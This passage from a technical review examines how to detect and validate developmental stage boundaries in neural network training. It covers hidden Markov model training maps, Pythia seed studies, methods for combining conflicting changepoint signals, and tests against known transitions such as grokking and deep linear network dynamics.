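where μ(h) is the state's mean, C(h) its covariance matrix and z the checkpoint's metrics. The derivative is g(k) minus the average of g over all the states, weighted by their current probabilities. A metric with a large absolute value in this list has a strong influence on the assignment. For each change of state, they report the three most influential metrics, along with the difference between the two states' means.

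A metric with very little noise can dominate this ranking. If two independent metrics both shift by 1 between two states, but their standard deviations within each state are 0.5 and 0.1, the second has 25 times the influence. The ranking explains why the model placed a boundary, but it does not show which metric is closest to the cause of the change. When two metrics are nearly copies, small differences in noise can determine which one ranks higher.

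### Training maps from 40 seeds

Hu and colleagues trained 40 runs on each of four tasks, with runs of the same task differing only in the random seed. Two of the tasks, modular addition and sparse parities, show grokking. In sparse parities, a network has to learn which 3 of 40 input bits determine the answer. The other two tasks were image classification on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The researchers then repeated modular addition with changes that stabilise training, and CIFAR-100 with changes that destabilise it. The 14 metrics depend only on the weights and biases, so computing them requires no data.

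They drew each fitted HMM as a "training map", a diagram of the states with arrows for the transitions that occurred in at least one run. To relate the maps to learning, they regressed each run's convergence time (when validation accuracy first passed a threshold) on the share of the run spent in each state.

| Task | States with 14 metrics | States with one metric | Paths through the map | R² for convergence time |
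|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | Several | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | One | 0.514 |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 13 | Several | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | One | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | Several | 0.905 |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | One | 0.049 |

In modular addition, every run began in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. The fastest of three featured paths went directly from state 1 to state 3. One slower path passed through state 2, and the other through state 5 and then state 2. The L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct move, 0.59 on the move to state 2, and 2.08 on the move to state 5. The weights in the slower runs therefore shrank either too little or too much just after memorisation. In sparse parities, the norm fell on the fast path and rose at the start of the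 slow one.

These maps do not match grokking closely enough to serve as a boundary detector. The network memorised the training examples while in state 1, so no boundary marks that transition. In the stabilised version, the network also memorised them within the first state, and it generalised within the last. Hu and colleagues used the map to explain why some runs generalise later than others, but did not report how far any boundary lay from the epoch of generalisation.

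In the regression for modular addition, the coefficients for states 1, 2 and 5 are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95, while the other three lie between −0.20 and 0.18. This is roughly what one would expect if runs converged soon after entering state 3, because convergence time would then be close to the total time spent in states 1, 2 and 5. The high R² is therefore some indirect evidence that the boundary before state 3 tracks generalisation from run to run, possibly with a consistent lag.

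It also means that the regression is weak evidence about causes. Hu and colleagues call a state a "detour" if some runs skip it and its coefficient is positive, and they describe detours as slowing convergence. But any optional state that comes before generalisation will tend to have a positive coefficient, whether or not it slows learning. Their experiments with the training set-up are better evidence that forks in the map are associated with unstable training. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made modular addition converge about 30 times faster and left only one path. Removing batch normalisation and residual connections from the CIFAR-100 network created a fork. The 29 runs that took one branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and the 12 that took the other converged after about 7,300 (one run took both).

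For MNIST and the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, where all runs follow one path, the states barely predict convergence time. The R² of 0.094 for CIFAR-100 is about what would be expected by chance with 40 runs and five states. Stabilised modular addition also has one path, but the time spent in each state still explains about half of the variation in convergence time.

With the L2 norm as the only metric, selecting by BIC gave 5 to 15 states, compared with 3 to 6 for all 14 metrics. Hu and colleagues prefer fewer states because each is easier to interpret. But the smaller number may partly reflect BIC's penalty on parameters, since going from five states to six adds 13 parameters with one metric and up to 130 with 14. The comparison also doesn't show whether using all 14 metrics put boundaries any closer to memorisation or generalisation than using the L2 norm alone.

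They also fitted an HMM to five published runs of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. The average weight first moved in opposite directions in two groups of runs, which the HMM represented as two different states. It later reached about the same value in all five runs. The loss fell at nearly the same rate throughout. A loss-based detector would miss this difference, but nobody has shown that the two groups computed anything different.

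### Fifty language model runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. They used the same 14 metrics and fixed the number of states at five, which was close to the BIC optimum for every size. The average steps at which the runs changed state were:

| Parameters | First boundary | Second | Third | Fourth |
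|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million, without two unstable runs | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

In the four smaller sizes, the boundaries varied by at most about 3,500 steps between seeds. The paper's text places the second and third boundaries between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but in these figures they fall between 18,000 and 73,000.

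The HMM succeeded most clearly at finding runs that went wrong. Two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, had final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average and sudden spikes in their training loss. They were also the only two of the 50 runs whose path through the map was not a straight line. Both entered state 2 early, never reached state 3, and left the usual path well before their accuracy fell. This is a useful check on the HMM because it was fitted without accuracy or loss.

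The HMM would have been less useful as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy from its states. With all the steps, the R² for the largest models was 0.99, but most of that comes from one run. In the paper's values for each seed, seed 4 is so far below the others that a variable marking only that run would explain about 90% of the variance. For the 70-million-parameter models, the R² was 0.41, and ten runs with five states would give about 0.44 by chance.

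States fitted to smaller models also distinguished the two unstable runs. An HMM trained on the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models, then applied to the largest ones, gave an R² of 0.96 or 0.97, though an HMM trained on the smallest models gave only 0.18. This suggests that researchers could reuse a fitted HMM on larger models, where training many seeds costs too much. But these results also depend largely on the same two runs.

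None of this tests the boundaries against known transitions. Van der Wal and colleagues note that step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) roughly matches the point at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The first HMM boundary is near that point only for the 160-million-parameter models. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the connection between states and circuits to future work, and warn that the timing of early state changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal it. If the timing of both the boundary and the induction heads barely varies between runs, comparing seeds can't show whether they move together. Researchers would have to deliberately change when the induction heads form, as Olsson and colleagues did.

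### Four ways of ordering the training data

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* used an HMM to test whether the order of the training data changes the stages themselves or only how long they last. It compared random order with three sorted orders, based on the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. It fit the HMM to runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model under all four orders, trying 1 to 20 states. Five states scored best on both BIC and AIC, a related criterion with a lighter penalty.

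All four orders produced the same sequence of states. Runs sorted by word frequency stayed longer in one of the middle states, and the other two sorted orders stayed longer in the state after it. The study concludes that sorting the data does not create new stages, at least in a model with five states.

A shared sequence of hidden states is weak evidence for shared stages, because a shared trend could also produce it. If the weights grow steadily in every run, a joint HMM will divide that growth into the same ordered states regardless of data order, and runs whose weights grow more slowly will spend longer in some of those states.

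To check the states, the study compared them with accuracy, gradient noise scale and singular entropy. Gradient noise scale is the variance of the gradient relative to its squared size. Singular entropy, as the study defines it, is high when a few singular values of the output layer dominate the rest. In models with up to 160 million parameters, singular entropy rose sharply late in training with random order, but not with the ascending sorted orders. The study treats this as a difference within a shared state. The HMM may instead have missed a real transition, because most of its metrics are averages over many weight matrices, and a large change in one matrix may barely affect them.

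### When a trend becomes a row of states

An HMM state has a fixed mean, but the metrics drift throughout training, so the model can fit a smooth trend only by cutting it into several states. CIFAR-100 is a likely example. Hu and colleagues describe learning there as smooth, yet five states gave the best BIC, and the L1 and L2 norms rose at every transition between them. The boundaries in the smallest Pythia models may also come from splitting a smooth trend. After the first boundary, at step 5,000, the states last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, as you would expect if the model were dividing a steady trend into equal parts.

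BIC doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example, a signal rises steadily by 20 noise standard deviations over 100 checkpoints. If a run can only stay in its state or move to the next one, a rough calculation gives the lowest BIC at five or six states, although there is no transition. With 40 such runs, the lowest BIC is at ten or more states. Training more seeds makes the problem worse because the improvement in fit from each extra state grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

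A simple test is to compare the HMM's stages with stages of equal length. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) makes this comparison for a different kind of sequence, small classifiers trained on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews. Guan fitted an HMM to the classifiers' weights in chronological order. Classifiers did better on data from other periods in the same state than on data from other states, by 0.1092 on a standard accuracy score for Reddit and 0.0184 for Yelp. Dividing the timeline into the same number of equal blocks gave advantages of 0.1041 and 0.0167.

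The equal blocks therefore reproduced 95% and 91% of the HMM's advantage. The remaining difference was statistically significant. Guan suggests that the equal blocks did so well because each timeline has a few large shifts that almost any division into blocks would catch. Gradual change would produce much the same result. Neither of the two Pythia studies reports the corresponding test for a training run, which would check whether HMM boundaries lie closer to known transitions than equally spaced boundaries do.

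Another remedy is an autoregressive HMM, which Hu and colleagues suggest for future work. Each state has a rule for predicting the next checkpoint's metrics from the current ones, so a steady rise can be a single state and a boundary marks a change in how the metrics move. With 14 metrics, the rule can add as many as 196 parameters per state, so the model would probably need fewer metrics.

### Stage lengths

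If the probability of leaving a state is fixed, the length of a stage follows a geometric distribution. The most likely length is then a single checkpoint, and the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. Real stages can be far more regular. In the smallest Pythia models, the second stage lasts about 33 checkpoints, which implies a standard deviation of about 32, but the boundaries at its two ends varied by about 1 and 3.5 checkpoints.

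This mismatch often has little effect, because evidence from 14 metrics over several checkpoints easily outweighs the penalty for switching states. It matters more for small changes, where building in the fact that a stage usually lasts 30 checkpoints would help keep the model from labeling a brief fluctuation as a new stage. Hidden semi-Markov models allow each state to have its own distribution of lengths.

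The transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states from one checkpoint to the next, regardless of how many training steps separate them. Pythia has 11 checkpoints before step 1,000 and one every 1,000 steps afterwards. A hidden Markov model fitted to these checkpoints gives a run the same chance of leaving a given state between steps 1 and 2 as between steps 100,000 and 101,000. A researcher can reduce this problem by fitting the model to checkpoints spaced more evenly on whichever time axis suits the expected transitions.

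### Covariances and near-duplicate metrics

Estimating an invertible full covariance matrix for 14 metrics requires at least 15 checkpoints, and a stable estimate requires many more. A state that covered only the checkpoints before step 1,000 would have just 11 in a single Pythia run. Ten runs provide 110, which is still not many for estimating 105 variances and covariances, especially since neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. The BERT analysis had 140 checkpoints, 28 from each of five runs, to divide among all its states.

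An HMM with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between metrics, needs only 14 variances per state, but it treats near-duplicate metrics as independent evidence. In the two-state example above, the most likely path visits the upper state for a single reading only if that reading exceeds 3.9. If the HMM receives four copies of the same metric, the evidence is four times as large and a reading of 1.7 is enough. Noise alone produces a reading that high at about 1 checkpoint in 24, compared with 1 in 25,000 for the 3.9 threshold.

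The 14 weight metrics overlap a great deal. Multiplying every weight and bias by 1.1 would change 12 of them and leave only the two ratios the same. In a network with normalisation layers, rescaling many of the weights has little effect on the outputs, so a change in overall scale could produce a boundary without a transition in what the network computes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics are related and recommend using a wide variety of them so that the hidden-state model can use their interactions.

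Full covariances avoid the double counting but can give great weight to tiny differences between near-duplicate metrics. Suppose two standardised metrics have a correlation of 0.99 within a state. If one rises by 0.21 standard deviations and the other falls by the same amount, each change is small. But the difference between the metrics has moved by about three of its own standard deviations, which is a large shift under the model.

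Removing near-duplicate metrics before fitting the model is therefore better than relying on the covariances. An HMM fitted to held-out loss, one curvature statistic, the LLC and a probe score would need only 14 parameters per state, even with full covariances. These signals are also more informative about what the network computes than weight norms are. The main obstacle is compute, because an HMM benefits from many runs. Hoogland and colleagues needed roughly 200 GPU hours for one detailed LLC curve, so 40 seeds would take 8,000 hours at that rate.

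## Checking whether the combination has hidden a disagreement

Voting, joint segmentation and hidden Markov models can all return a single boundary even when the signals change at different times. To detect such a disagreement, the researcher has to compare when each signal changes.

In an invented run, four detectors each find one boundary. In log10 of the training step, the boundary is at 3.80 for the loss, 3.85 for a curvature statistic, 3.82 for a probe score and 4.20 for the LLC. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, or about 12% of the step number.

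The mean is 3.9175, which is step 8,270, but no signal has a boundary there. The first three signals have boundaries around step 6,660, and the LLC has its boundary at step 15,850. If the errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval from step 7,390 to step 9,260, which contains none of the four boundaries.

### Measuring the disagreement

The heterogeneity statistic Q compares the spread of the dates with the spread that their standard errors would produce:

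Q = the sum, over all signals, of (date − mean date)² / (standard error)²

When the standard errors differ, the mean gives more weight to the more precise dates. In the example, the squared deviations add up to 0.1077, and dividing by 0.05² gives a Q of about 43. If all four signals marked the same moment and the standard errors were right, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of signals. It would average 3 and exceed 43 about twice in a billion cases. The LLC contributes 32 of the 43, and without it Q falls to 0.5 with 2 degrees of freedom.

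Random error of the stated size therefore can't explain the gap. Q doesn't identify the cause, or which signal is wrong, if any is. Q also depends heavily on the standard errors. If they were 0.15 instead of 0.05, Q would be 4.8, which chance alone would exceed about 19% of the time. As *Confidence intervals for the between-study variance in random-effects meta-analysis* points out, the usual calculation treats estimated standard errors as if they were known exactly. To estimate the standard error of a stage boundary, the researcher can add resampled blocks of noise to the fitted curve many times, rerun the detector each time, and measure how much the boundary moves.

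A low Q is weak evidence of agreement. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, warns in its handbook that the test has low power when there are few estimates to compare. If one of the four signals really changes 0.10 later than the others, which is 26% more steps, Q passes its 5% threshold of 7.8 only about 27% of the time. Shared errors also lower Q, which makes real differences harder to notice. If every pair of dates has an error correlation of 0.6, Q averages 1.2 instead of 3 when the signals agree. Q also leaves out any signal that gave no boundary, so it could not have flagged the regression model's boundary at step 320,000, which only the LLC showed.

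Physicists often have to average conflicting measurements. The Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles the measured properties of particles, divides Q by its degrees of freedom. If the ratio is 1 or less and the PDG knows of no problem with the data, it accepts the average. If the ratio is somewhat above 1, the PDG multiplies the average's error by the square root of the ratio. If the ratio is very large, it may give no average at all. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) traces this way of increasing the error to a proposal Birge made almost a century ago.

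In the example the ratio is 14.4, so the error grows by a factor of 3.8 and the 95% interval widens to steps 5,390 to 12,680. The interval is still centred on step 8,270 and still excludes the LLC's boundary. Enlarging the error makes sense if all the detectors are less precise than the researcher thought, but it doesn't help if the signals are responding to different events.

### An error, a lag or two events

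If all the detectors mark the same part of a change, three explanations for the gap remain. An error in one signal is usually the easiest to check, and Cochrane's advice on conflicting results begins with rechecking the data. The researcher can repeat the LLC estimates with other random seeds and sampler settings, and inspect the unsmoothed curve. If the boundary moves to around step 6,660, the gap came from measurement error.

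If the LLC's boundary stays where it is, the researcher should not drop the LLC just because the other signals disagree with it. The PDG notes that the main body of the data, rather than the outlier, is wrong often enough to matter. In the example, a cut in the learning rate near step 6,660 could have changed the loss, the curvature and the probe score at the same time.

The second explanation is that all four signals respond to one event, but the LLC responds late. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured such lags in 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The previous-token head, which is the first half of the induction circuit, passed a threshold 825 to 1,125 steps before the network could reliably copy repeated sequences, with a median of 975. The training loss passed its threshold a median of only 50 steps before. The runs crossed each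 threshold in almost exactly the order in which they later learned to copy, even though the two boundaries were around 900 steps apart. One can therefore check for a lag by repeating the measurement on other runs and seeing whether the gap stays the same.

The third explanation is that there were two separate events. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in language models that learn to fill in missing words. During a brief window, some attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations, and the loss dropped steeply at the same time. Grammatical abilities appeared later. The researchers manipulated this attention structure during training and showed that the abilities depended on it. A boundary at the average of the two dates would mark neither event.

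Two events can also produce a stable gap if the first causes the second. To separate them, the researcher has to make one happen without the other. Howe trained networks on text without repetition, which induction heads need in order to form. In the original artificial language, the previous-token head did not form in any of ten such runs. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and the head formed in all ten runs without repetition. The two changes are therefore clearly separate in the second language, although they look like one event in the first.

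A check that takes less work is to look for a small change in each signal at the step where the others change. If the loss also bends slightly near step 15,850 and the LLC near step 6,660, it is more likely that there were two events, each affecting the signals by different amounts. But closeness in time is poor evidence that changes are connected. In one run in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), a statistic for the attention weights began rising near step 50,000, around the minimum of the loss, and peaked near step 75,000. The paper declines to infer that either change explains the other.

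### Estimating each signal's usual lag

The lag explanation has a simple model:

observed date = event date in that run + usual lag of that signal + noise

With only one run, the model fits any four boundaries perfectly. Its five unknowns are one event date and four lags. Adding a constant to every lag and subtracting it from the event date doesn't change the predicted boundaries, so the researcher has to fix one lag by convention. There are then four unknowns for four boundaries. Ten runs provide 40 boundaries for ten event dates and three free lags, which leaves 27 degrees of freedom to test whether the lags are constant across runs.

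In the example, the LLC's date is 0.38 later than the average of the other three, with a standard error of about 0.06 from noise. A constant lag would fit well if five runs gave gaps of 0.38, 0.35, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.39, but not if they gave 0.38, 0.02, −0.01, 0.71 and 0.04. A constant gap is informative only if the event's date varies between runs. Howe found that induction emerged at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five sets of public Pythia checkpoints examined, so a constant gap between signals there would show little.

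A common convention is to make the lags average zero. If every signal has a boundary in every run, the estimated event date is then the plain mean, which in the example is again step 8,270. The correction changes the date only when some boundaries are missing. For example, if the LLC always lags and one run has no LLC boundary, the plain mean for that run is too early, and the model corrects it. For training runs, it is better to set the lag of a direct measurement, such as the attention pattern of induction heads, to zero, because the event date then has a clear meaning.

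The lags may also change with the training set-up. In Howe's experiments, halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap about 2.3 times as long. But across 80 runs with various settings, the earlier signal came at a fairly steady fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843. A constant fraction is a constant difference in log steps, here about 0.07, which is one reason to fit the model on a log axis. A lag of that size would explain less than a fifth of the gap in the example.

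Other signals are less regular. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, which is related to curvature. This measure rose before grokking, and this lead grew slightly faster than the time to grokking did. But the formula fitted for one task can't hold for slow runs, because it predicts a lead longer than the time to grokking when grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps.

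Xu also tracked how concentrated the weights' movement was in one direction. This concentration began to fall before grokking in a nested-bracket task, but after grokking in a task that turns commands into actions. A lag estimated on one task can therefore have the wrong sign on another. The timing also depends on the type of change. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the same signal responded about eight epochs before accuracy did when an intervention acted gradually, and within a single batch when the intervention was catastrophic.

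### Dating first or averaging first

Economists face a similar choice when they date the peaks and troughs of the business cycle. They can date each series separately and then combine the dates, or combine the series into one index and date that. Stock and Watson (2010), in *Indicators for Dating Business Cycles*, compared the two approaches on 270 monthly US series covering 15 turning points. When they combined the separate dates using the lag model above, the results were usually within about a month of the dates from two combined indexes. Dating each series first also gave 95% confidence intervals of ±0.8 to ±1.8 months, which were not available for the indexes.

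When the signals disagree, dating each one and averaging the dates can give quite a different result from averaging the curves and dating the average. Suppose that each of the four training signals in the invented run makes a clean jump of the same height. The mean of their dates is step 8,270. The averaged curve makes three quarters of its rise around step 6,660 and the rest at step 15,850, so the best single split on a log axis is near step 6,600. This is about the date most of the signals give, and the detector may miss the LLC's later jump because it is only a quarter of the averaged curve's full rise. But averaging the curves first can reveal a small change that the signals share, as joint segmentation can.

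Stock and Watson (2014), in *Estimating turning points using large data sets*, recommend the mode (the most common date) over the mean. For the March 1991 trough, most series turned between December 1990 and July 1991, but a smaller group, mainly employment series, turned in early 1992. The mode was within half a month of the official date, while the mean was about two months after it, even after correcting for average lags.

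The mode can still hide a disagreement. Around the business-cycle peak of December 2007, the series' dates formed two clusters, one six months before the official date and a slightly smaller one two months after. The mode fell in the earlier cluster, and its standard error of only 1.1 months did not reveal the later one. With four training signals, a mode means very little, and plotting the four dates is more informative.

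Stock and Watson assumed that each period they examined contained exactly one turning point. That is reasonable when a committee has already established that a recession happened, but in a training run it rules out the possibility of two events without testing it.

### What to report with a combined boundary

A combined result should include each signal's own boundary and its uncertainty, along with a list of the signals that support the combined boundary. It should also say which signals showed no change and which the researcher did not measure. Joint methods that let a change affect only some signals produce such a list themselves. Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with each signal left out. For the mean in the invented run, this gives:

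| Signal | Its own boundary (95% interval) | Mean of the other three | Q of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6,310 (5,040–7,910) | 9,050 | 35.7 |
| Curvature | 7,080 (5,650–8,870) | 8,710 | 40.6 |
| Probe score | 6,610 (5,270–8,280) | 8,910 | 38.0 |
| LLC | 15,850 (12,650–19,860) | 6,660 | 0.5 |

The disagreement disappears only when the local learning coefficient (LLC) is left out. This identifies the LLC as the signal to investigate but does not justify excluding it. Cochrane recommends reporting results with and without an outlier, and warns that researchers can almost always find some feature of the outlier that seems to justify dropping it.

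In a vote, leaving out one signal can remove a boundary. With a quorum of three, the boundary near step 6,660 disappears if any one of the loss, the curvature or the probe score is left out. For a joint method or a hidden Markov model, the researcher has to refit the whole model and reset its thresholds each time a signal is left out. Near-duplicate signals, such as the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue, should be left out together, or the result will look more robust than it is.

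The report should also include each detector's settings, because they affect the dates. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) notes that how far its signal precedes grokking depends on the alarm threshold, and it reports each lead time with a false-alarm rate and a confidence interval.

### One segmentation or several

Comparing many runs is much easier with one list of stages per run, since four signals on 50 runs would give 200 lists. A combination rule fixed in advance also prevents a researcher from picking whichever of the four lists best fits a favoured explanation. When the signals agree, combining four independent dates for a boundary halves the standard error.

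But a combination rule also involves arbitrary choices. For example, one of the economists' indexes gave industrial production 58% of the weight, while two others gave it 13% and 14%. The first index put the January 1980 peak ten months earlier than the other two did. A single list of boundaries also loses the order in which signals change, which can be the most useful finding. In Howe's runs, the previous-token head gave almost 1,000 steps of warning before copying emerged, and averaging its boundary with the loss boundary would hide about half of that. Some signals may not share the same stages, as when curvature and the LLC moved in opposite directions for part of the regression model's training.

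If the signals agree after the researcher corrects for lags estimated on other runs, it is reasonable to report a single boundary. Otherwise, it is better to report the conflicting dates or a range. The Particle Data Group reports the masses of many short-lived particles as ranges rather than averages, and each range probably includes the true value.

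## Testing a combined detector on known transitions

When signals indicate different training steps for a transition, only runs with known transitions can show which way of combining them works. Such a test can easily be biased towards the combined detector, which has more settings to adjust than a single signal and so is more likely to overfit the runs used for scoring.

### Fixing the dates

Before running any detector, the researcher needs a rule that dates each transition without using the signals under test. The images in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* came from a simulator, so the author knew which factors had generated each image and could train a probe to read them from the network. The author used the probe's score to date each decline, and none of the eleven signals under test used labels. The onset was the first checkpoint after the peak at which the score had fallen by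 a fifth of its eventual drop. The author settled on this rule after inspecting 131 runs and applied it unchanged to 16 later ones. Fixing it before looking at any runs would have been safer.

Small details of the rule used to date a transition can shift the result by thousands of steps. Xu counted a network as having grokked once its test accuracy was at least 98% at three evaluations in a row. In one run with a high learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, then swung above and below it until step 11,900. Requiring only one evaluation at 98% would have dated grokking 11,000 steps earlier.

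Howe originally dated an ability from the moment a run reached half its maximum score. In one set of Pythia checkpoints, an outlier late in training made this rule fail, so Howe replaced it with a fixed threshold.

The researcher should also choose the tolerance window at this point, before seeing any detector's boundaries.

### Tuning on some runs and scoring on others

Everything adjustable should be set using the tuning runs, including the smoothing, the penalties, the quorum, any weights and lags, and the choice of the best single signal. All checkpoints from one run must be on the same side of the split, since neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

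Mehendale and Chopra (2026) split their runs this way in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, of which 29 grokked, at steps ranging from 6,500 to 21,000. Their signal was the effective rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. They used the first 15 seeds to define a measure of timing, the step at which the effective rank falls fastest. In these runs, that step came an average of 964 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. They trained 15 new seeds only after defining this measure, and the gap in those runs averaged 850 steps with a standard deviation of 524.

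A researcher who subtracted 964 steps from each date would therefore have dated grokking in the new runs with a typical error of about 540 steps. A combined detector would find that accuracy hard to beat, and the signal that achieves it is computed from the weights alone, without any data.

Choosing a detector in hindsight can make a mediocre one look good. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* paired eleven signals with three alarm rules, and the best pairings were on time for 9 of 26 declines. If every pairing had only a 20% chance of being on time for each decline, a pairing picked beforehand would have about a 6% chance of reaching 9 or more, while the best of 33 independent pairings would have about an 87% chance. The real pairings are not independent, so their chance would be lower than 87%.

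Combined detectors have the same problem. A vote among four signals can be set up in 28 ways, depending on which signals are included and how many must agree, even before the researcher chooses a tolerance or smoothing. If the researcher tries all 28 on the scoring runs and reports the best, the comparison with a single signal means very little.

### Counting false boundaries

A detector that finds more transitions may simply be reporting more boundaries. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* shows how strongly the two go together. Its signal follows the log-probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples, and measures how badly a linear model describes their movement over a short stretch of training. The test used 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, all with seeds kept out of the earlier analysis:

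| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms in other runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the run's baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times, in two windows running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times the run's baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The first rule raises an alarm in almost every run, so its longer lead (1,774 steps versus 1,068) is weak evidence that it is the better rule. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.93 for the signal, meaning that a grokking run gets a higher alarm score than a non-grokking run 93% of the time. But joining up the three rules in the table gives a curve with an area under it of only about 0.66. The AUROC must therefore reflect an easier task, probably because it does not require the alarm to come in time.

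The middle rule, which was chosen in advance, detected no grokking and gave no false alarms on another set of four seeds. Two detectors with equal false-boundary rates on the tuning runs can thus have quite different rates on the scoring runs. The safest approach is to vary each detector's threshold and plot how many transitions it recovers at each false-boundary rate. The researcher can then compare the detectors at the same rate and mark the threshold chosen in advance.

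Some of the runs should be controls without a transition, because a boundary detected in them can't mark grokking. Mehendale and Chopra had seven transformers that memorised their training data without generalising. The effective rank fell by 15–23% in these from step 4,000 onwards, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Before step 4,000 it fell in every run, because weight decay was shrinking the random initial weights. A changepoint method run on the whole curve could easily put a boundary in those early steps, so Mehendale and Chopra excluded them.

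They also tested a measure of how periodic the weights are, which rises as a network learns to solve modular addition with waves of a few frequencies. The measure gave an alarm before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked. But it also gave an alarm in all seven transformers that did not grok and in all five simpler networks trained on random labels, so without these controls its false alarms would have gone unnoticed.

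A control run can also be ambiguous. One of the seven used the same settings as the runs that grokked, but it had not grokked by step 25,000. Other seeds took up to 21,000 steps, so this run might have grokked with more training, and an alarm in it may have been premature rather than false. Howe separates such runs from those where the ability cannot form, for example because the training text has no repetition or the network has only one layer.

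Proving a low false-alarm rate takes more control runs than most studies have. If a detector gives no false alarms in 10 control runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Howe requires at least five controls on each side of a split, but with no false alarms in five runs, the rate could still be as high as 45%. To show that fewer than 5% of runs would give a false alarm, a researcher needs 59 control runs with no false alarms.

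### Boundaries that ignore the signals

A useful detector has to recover more transitions than the same number of boundaries placed without looking at the run. Suppose the tolerance window extends 5% of the run's length on either side of each transition. Five evenly spaced boundaries would then recover about half of all transitions, if transitions are equally likely to fall anywhere in the run. Random boundaries do a little worse because their windows can overlap. If transitions tend to come early, the researcher should space the boundaries evenly on a log scale of training steps, because otherwise they will be too easy to beat.

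A harder baseline to beat is always guessing the average transition step from the tuning runs. In Howe's 30 small language models, the ability to copy repeated text emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed guess of step 6,525 would never be wrong by more than 875 steps. With a tolerance of 900 steps, that guess recovers every transition, and no detector can score higher. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, even the best fixed guess can be wrong by more than 7,000 steps, so a detector has to use the signals to do well. The test therefore needs runs in which the transition step varies by much more than the tolerance.

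The test also needs many transitions. Suppose the combined detector finds 80% of them and the best single signal finds 70%, with 15% found only by the combined detector and 5% only by the single signal. By a standard calculation, the test would need about 155 transitions to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. With three transitions per run, that is at least 52 runs, and probably more, since transitions in the same run are not independent. Detecting grokking in 4 of 5 runs, as in the table above, is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 28% and 99%.

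### Three transitions with exact dates

Before spending compute on real networks, a researcher can check a detector on one whose transitions have exact dates. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the learning dynamics of deep linear networks in 2013. These networks have several layers of weights but nothing nonlinear between them, so the whole network only multiplies its input by a matrix. The task splits into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. For two layers that start with small, matching weights, the amount u that the network has learned of a mode follows

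du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with the time constant set to 1. Learning is slow at first, because the gradient in each layer is proportional to the weight in the other, and it slows again as the error disappears. The equation makes the ratio u/(s − u) grow as e^(2st). If u starts at u₀, the ratio starts at u₀/(s − u₀), and it reaches 1 when the network has learned half of the mode. That happens at

t = (1/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

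The loss is half the sum of (s − u)² over the modes, so learning a mode completely lowers it by about s²/2. With u₀ = 0.01 and three modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, this gives:

| Strength | Half learned at | From 10% to 90% learned | Total fall in loss | Fastest fall in loss per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.47–1.02 | 8 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.77–1.87 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.20–3.40 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

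The third transition is hard to see in the loss. It lowers the loss by one sixteenth as much as the first transition does, and its steepest slope is one sixty-fourth as steep. The transitions also overlap. The total loss falls fastest near t = 0.66 and more and more slowly after that, so a rule based on peaks in the slope detects only one transition.

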